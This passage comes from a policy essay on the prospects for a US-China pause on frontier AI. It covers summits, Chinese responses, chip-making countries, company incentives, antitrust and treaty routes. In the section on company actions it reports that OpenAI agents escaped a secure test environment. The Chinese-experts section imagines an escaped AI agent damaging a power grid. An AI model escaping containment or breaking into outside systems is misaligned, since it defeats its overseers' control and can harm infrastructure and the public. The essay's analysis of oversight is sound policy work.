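Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two countries' armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. None of this limits training runs. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments", and that Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

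The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" but quoted no terms. It also said Trump had described a shared interest in superintelligence, which the two men had not defined. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

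In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for better communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, but not in the English version, Trump proposes closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "superintelligence" (超级智能), presumably in his sense of the word. Xinhua mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

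Both sets of accounts could be true, since leaders discuss more than their staffs write down. But if only one party has described an understanding, the other has very little to comply with. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on that morning. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the idea would work.

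### Beijing's two replies to Amodei

China's government has twice responded to Amodei's proposals for slowing AI. His September essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead. Castillo and Chan report that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Stan's (2026) headline reads *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

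In his November essay, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. But in early December he said that if a truly global and verifiable pause included China, "then yes, we should do it". He thought such a pause very unlikely, especially one that lasted long, but added that "we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he still opposes an American pause without China.

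Asked about this on 8 December, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was much milder than Guo had been. She called for "genuine multilateralism", for measures to prevent AI from "getting out of control", and for "a global governance framework based on broad consensus", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). She neither accepted nor rejected a pause in these remarks. Her tone was probably milder partly because Amodei was now proposing to include China rather than to hold it back.

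Amodei's condition is what a player in a stag hunt would say: I will stop if you do and I can check. A government that saw the situation this way could make the same offer at little risk, because it would not have to stop unless its rival did. Neither Washington nor Beijing made this offer in its published statements on the September and November summits. Trump has rejected calls for a pause because, he says, it would give China an edge. Beijing may also think it would gain by racing, or it may want a pause but suspect that Washington would use the inspections against it; Mao's answer is consistent with both.

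### What Chinese experts say

Chinese scholars who work on AI and security are more specific than their government about what dialogue with Washington should cover. Xiao, whose centre at Tsinghua has run unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019, writes that it should be about "managing shared risks, reducing misunderstandings, building technical confidence". She criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared dangers while it expands sanctions and export controls, and Beijing because it "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda".

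Xiao would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two governments' interests overlap most. They could agree on infrastructure that AI-enabled cyberattacks must never target, and each could name an official for the other to call in an AI emergency. A technical working group would compare methods for testing models. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions right before talks. BigGo Finance reported that the United States had tightened limits on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting.

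In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026), Xiao warns that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent". If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and damaged a Chinese power grid, for example, the damage would look much like an attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao hopes the two countries can come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. But he expects little openness about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems in the near term, because verification is difficult and trust is low. He would rather persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 principle on nuclear weapons.

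Xiao's programme contains no limit on training, and many American specialists are just as cautious. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to avoid negotiation, and endorse a colleague's idea of "parallel" action, in which each country takes safety measures for its own reasons. They quote a former Biden administration official, Chris McGuire, who wants to go further, with agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to expect of two governments that hardly trust each other.

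Parallel action can produce better tests and an emergency phone line, because those are worth having even if the other side does nothing. It can't produce a pause unless both governments already want to pause regardless of what the other does. It could still help indirectly, because officials who have handled a few incidents together would have a better idea of whether the other side keeps its word. That confidence is missing in a stag hunt, where each government prefers a joint pause but will pause only if it expects the other to.

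### Countries that make the chips

A pause would also need the consent of countries that neither government controls. Friedman argues that Plan A treats these countries as a complication when they are a central part of the problem. He expects them to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and their industries' profits. The last column of the table below applies his list to four of these countries.

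| Place | What AI developers depend on it for | What it might demand |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Making most of the advanced chips | Protection, since its factories give other countries a reason to defend it |
| South Korea | Much of the memory that AI chips need | Freedom to go on supplying data centres that run existing models |
| Netherlands | The most advanced chip-printing machines | Compensation or exemptions for lost sales |
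| Japan | Materials and equipment for chip factories | The same, and a say in the rules |

The losses to chip-making countries would depend on the kind of pause. Under a ban on large training runs, people would still use existing models, so chip factories would still have customers. A cap on chip production, which Davidson prefers, would directly reduce these countries' most valuable exports, while the American and Chinese AI companies would keep their products.

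American pressure has worked on some of these governments before. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2023, but they were helping an ally hold back a rival. Under a pause, the United States would be asking them to accept inspectors and lost income as part of a bargain with that rival.

Beijing doesn't recognize Taiwan as a state and would object to its signing a treaty as one. Negotiators got around this problem at the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". A similar formula might allow inspections of Taiwan's factories, but Taiwanese leaders would watch closely for signs that the United States and China were trading away their security. At the Shenzhen meeting, according to Xinhua, Xi told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

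### Countries that fear being left out

Most governments have neither frontier developers nor an essential part of the supply chain. They worry about access to advanced models, and events in 2026 gave them reason to. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 150 organizations in 15 countries so they could repair their software, but included no Chinese institution. A month after US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models, the more capable one was still available only to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

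A pause could make this inequality permanent. Companies in two countries would keep the strongest models, and all other countries would have promised not to build their own. Open-weight Chinese models offer these countries some insurance, because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. Beijing is courting other countries with open models and has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. An agreement that banned new open releases on safety grounds would remove both the insurance and one of China's main sources of influence. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any American pressure on open models as an attempt to hold it back.

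Sun insists that cooperation between the two powers should not become a "G2" that governs AI for everyone. Other countries would agree with Sun, but seeking the "broad consensus" that Mao asked for would give many governments a chance to delay. If a pause has to begin quickly, it may be better to let the two powers start and promise the others a vote by a fixed date.

Britain is trying to bring a larger group of countries together. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial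 uses of AI. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026), Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law.

The compact as announced is not a pause. Its advantage is the G20's membership, which includes the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands is represented only through the EU. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the vaguest text will probably get Burnham the most signatures. Xi already uses the phrase "human control", which commits a government to very little. Disclosure of incidents would be more useful because it would extend the channel that Washington and Beijing set up in September to about eighteen other members.

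### States that stay outside

A country that refused to sign could train its own models. With 20,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, it would need about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025. With less computing power, it could download a strong open-weight model and train it further. A thousand chips could perform 10²⁴ operations of this further training in a month, ten times what the MIRI draft would allow its members. The country could also take in companies and researchers who wanted to leave the countries that had paused, or rent data centres to a signatory's covert project.

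A pause between two countries can break down even if an outsider is unlikely to overtake them. In the stag hunt with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, a mutual pause is worth 6 points to each country, racing alone is worth 5 and falling behind is worth 1. If there is a one-in-five chance that an outsider will overtake both countries during the pause, the pause is worth only 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1, or 5 points. Racing would then be worth just as much to each country, provided it let that country beat the outsider. If the chance of being overtaken were any greater, racing would be the better choice.

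Signatories could draw outsiders in with penalties and rewards, as governments did to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India still held back because they expected to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help with the costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

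States may delay joining an agreement if they expect to get its benefits anyway. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states help with civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections, so India got much of what the treaty offered without signing it. An AI agreement could discourage such delays by giving its best terms to countries that join early.

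Those terms might include access to the strongest existing models, chips for monitored data centres that only run those models, and votes on when to relax the limits. The main penalty would be losing access to new chips, cloud computing and customers. This could work well on most countries if the United States, China and the chip-making states all joined, because a country that stayed out would have almost nowhere else to buy. Its old chips would wear out within several years, and smugglers could replace only some of them. If China stayed out, it could supply itself and other countries that had refused to sign, so the threat of being cut off would lose most of its force.

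## How do companies and domestic politics affect the chances?

A government that joins a pause must make its own companies stop, and a US administration may also need the consent of Congress. The heads of several leading American companies have asked for limits that the White House rejects, but none of those companies has halted frontier development for long on its own.

### Why a company won't stop alone

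According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over China rarely exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would halve a company's three-month lead. After three months, a rival would have the better model to sell, and many customers could switch to it within days.

A developer also has to keep paying for its chips during a pause. If it rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, six weeks cost about $200 million. It could use the chips to serve customers or study safety, but its investors paid for them in the hope of a stronger model.

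Those investors now expect a great deal. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its prospectus. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". By December, OpenAI was telling employees to embrace Wall Street pressure ahead of a 2027 listing, according to a headline carried with International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit, but this gives them more protection against lawsuits than against a fall in the share price.

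Staff put pressure on AI companies both to keep up with rivals and to slow down. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models can leave for a rival, while others leave because they think their employer is moving too fast. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Amodei tries to use competition for staff to push other companies toward safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, although staying there also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic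 is therefore racing to superintelligence and drawing others into the race.

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slowed down alone would risk losing that advantage.

### What companies have done

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay the day it appeared, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of them, did not.

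Anthropic has since announced the most detailed voluntary steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Its safety and security teams can use the model immediately. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add 84 days in all.

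Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, writes that Amodei wanted the time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 technical employees are moving from teams that make models stronger to safety work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and would extend the delay if necessary.

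Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. This less noticed step may cost the company more than the 14-day wait, because it withholds a product from paying customers rather than a research tool from the company's own staff.

Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Parekh notes that the shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though this is weak evidence.

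OpenAI has also stopped training, but in response to an accident. According to a headline in Fortune, it paused training for the second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment in late September. Basu reports that a few days later the company unveiled products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, on the same day that a newspaper reported its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

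### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. Monitoring of a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
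2. An internal team that checks whether this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. The accord has no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

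The accord does not limit training, so even perfect compliance would not slow any company down. Its outside auditors could still be useful later, because a pause would need people inside the companies who know how the chips are being used. But these auditors report to the company's own board. Representative Ro Khanna wants them to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Without a change like that, an American negotiator could not use the auditors' findings to show China that American companies had stopped.

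### Concern or protection from competitors?

Many people suspect companies ask for limits to keep competitors out. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the first accusation outright.

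The circumstances give the suspicion some support. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking suits the leader. Amodei also wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

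But some of Amodei's requests would be odd for a company that only wanted protection. Companies that seek friendly regulation usually want one federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and some protection from lawsuits if they obey it. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead argues that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability. His proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most small firms, though they would make it more expensive to join the leaders. Anthropic also loses something by delaying, while its rivals have promised nothing in return.

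Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because lawyers encourage companies to disclose every risk they can think of as protection if things go wrong.

Principle and self-interest can coexist as motives for supporting regulation. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Self-interest can also help a treaty. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol, when it had reason to think it could sell the substitutes. Legislators can therefore assess a proposed limit without settling what Amodei believes, but they do have to check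 whether it would bind Anthropic as tightly as it binds everyone else and whether anyone outside the industry can enforce it.

### The antitrust problem

Companies could avoid the problem of going first by agreeing to slow down together, but in the United States that could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Good intentions are unlikely to excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution-control equipment, which closely resembles an agreement to hold back AI.

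On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that Amodei's essay and his rivals' approving replies amounted to an agreement to develop AI more slowly, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July statement by AI company employees (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules.

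The lawsuit looks weak on the public facts, because the executives endorsed a general idea and none of them is known to have promised the others a particular delay. But a serious pause would need that sort of promise, with dates and limits. The lawsuit may therefore do little damage to what companies have done so far but still make their lawyers unwilling to approve such a promise.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to mediate between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies seem to have asked for more than Amodei did. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid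 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing law already lets competitors cooperate on AI safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. Some specialists are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is more worried that fear of antitrust scrutiny will deter useful cooperation, such as joint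 testing and information sharing.

Joint testing is much easier to defend than a promise to withhold better products, so the sceptics' case is stronger for safety research than for a pause. The government can also help companies without a new exemption. The Justice Department can tell them in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though this doesn't stop private lawsuits. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give participants that follow the agreements a defence in court. Both options depend on an administration that wants to help.

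Antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to a pause that companies arrange before governments act. A pause ordered by law would avoid most of this problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

### Treaty or executive agreement?

An American president can commit the country to an international agreement in three main ways.

| Route | Who must approve | Example | Best suited to |
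|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | New START, by 71 votes to 26 in 2010 | A lasting regime |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house | The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 | A longer pause, or a lasting regime that can't win two thirds of the Senate |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | The Paris climate agreement, which Trump left twice | A short pause |

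If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. New START took more than eight months from signature to Senate approval, and the Senate never voted on SALT II. A president can make an executive agreement in a day, but the next president can drop it just as fast. A third option, an agreement passed by a majority in both houses of Congress, is easier than a treaty, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes to end debate.

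For a pause, starting soon matters more than permanence. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a pause that began in early 2027 could run for almost two years under the president who agreed to it. That is a little longer than the 19 months of cooperation in Gan's main example. A lasting regime would have to survive many presidents, and Chinese officials who remember the US withdrawal from the Iran deal would want a stronger commitment than one president's signature.

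A treaty would offer less security than it might seem to, because a US president may be able to leave it without the Senate's approval. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress can make leaving harder. In 2023 it passed a law that bars the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, and it could do the same for an AI agreement.

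Any of the three routes also needs a legal way to make companies comply. The government has used export controls to make Anthropic suspend models, but a general ban on training would be a much larger step. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A developer ordered to stop training could bring a similar case. A law requiring licences for large training runs would settle whether the government had the authority, and it would stay in force until Congress repealed it, even if a later president opposed the agreement.

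### Congress and the administration

The most ambitious bill so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the bill would also cover existing systems and reports that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

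On its own, such a law would impose the unilateral American pause that Amodei opposes and Trump says would help China. Congress could write it to take effect only when China adopts matching limits, much as Manheim proposed for all countries in 2023. That would give American negotiators something definite to offer.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly, pro-safety groups did well, and strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local contests, and a bill would still need Trump's signature or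 a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Trump's signature is doubtful. He has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", Fortune reports. Sacks mocked mandatory testing as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. When Amodei published his plan for legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

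The new Congress could do more for a later agreement than for an immediate pause. It can fund verification research, or require auditors to report to the government, through a spending or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto. It cannot negotiate with Beijing, so an agreement in the next two years would need Trump to change his mind.

### What voters want

In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published the month before, three quarters of respondents thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage.

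Neither figure measures support for a treaty. Candidates in the midterms talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and voters who worry about those issues might be satisfied with rules that don't restrict frontier training. They might also object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres. To measure support for a treaty, a pollster would have to ask about a pause that binds both the United States and China, and mention its downsides.

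Even public support for a specific treaty may not be enough. Polls in 1999 found large majorities in favor of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the US Senate rejected it 51 to 48. Public worry does make it safer for politicians to back limits on AI, and it could matter a great deal if a serious accident turned general unease into a demand for those limits.

### Pressures inside China

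Outsiders know much less about the equivalent pressures in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese companies already work under the world's most extensive AI regulations, with mandatory registration and testing of models, and these have not dramatically slowed innovation. The rules mostly cover what AI shows the public, so they are not evidence that Beijing would cap training, but developers are used to asking permission because of them.

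Beijing can also act fast against a company. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial firm Ant Group from selling shares two days before trading was due to start, and a long campaign against technology companies followed. Amodei predicted in December that China would slow itself down a bit on AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's control, International Business Times reports. This is an American executive's guess, and Beijing has since courted the same technology companies because it wants growth. In August 2025 the government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 90 percent adoption by 2030.

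Chinese leaders also face less public alarm about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. However, online surveys in China reach mostly urban and educated people.

China could easily ratify a treaty, since the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves treaties and follows the Party leadership. The same leadership could abandon a pause without a vote, and Chinese companies, courts and newspapers would be unable to object or tell anyone. American negotiators would therefore have to rely on inspections for warning that China was abandoning the pause. In the United States, such a warning might come from a lawsuit, a resignation or a hearing in Congress.
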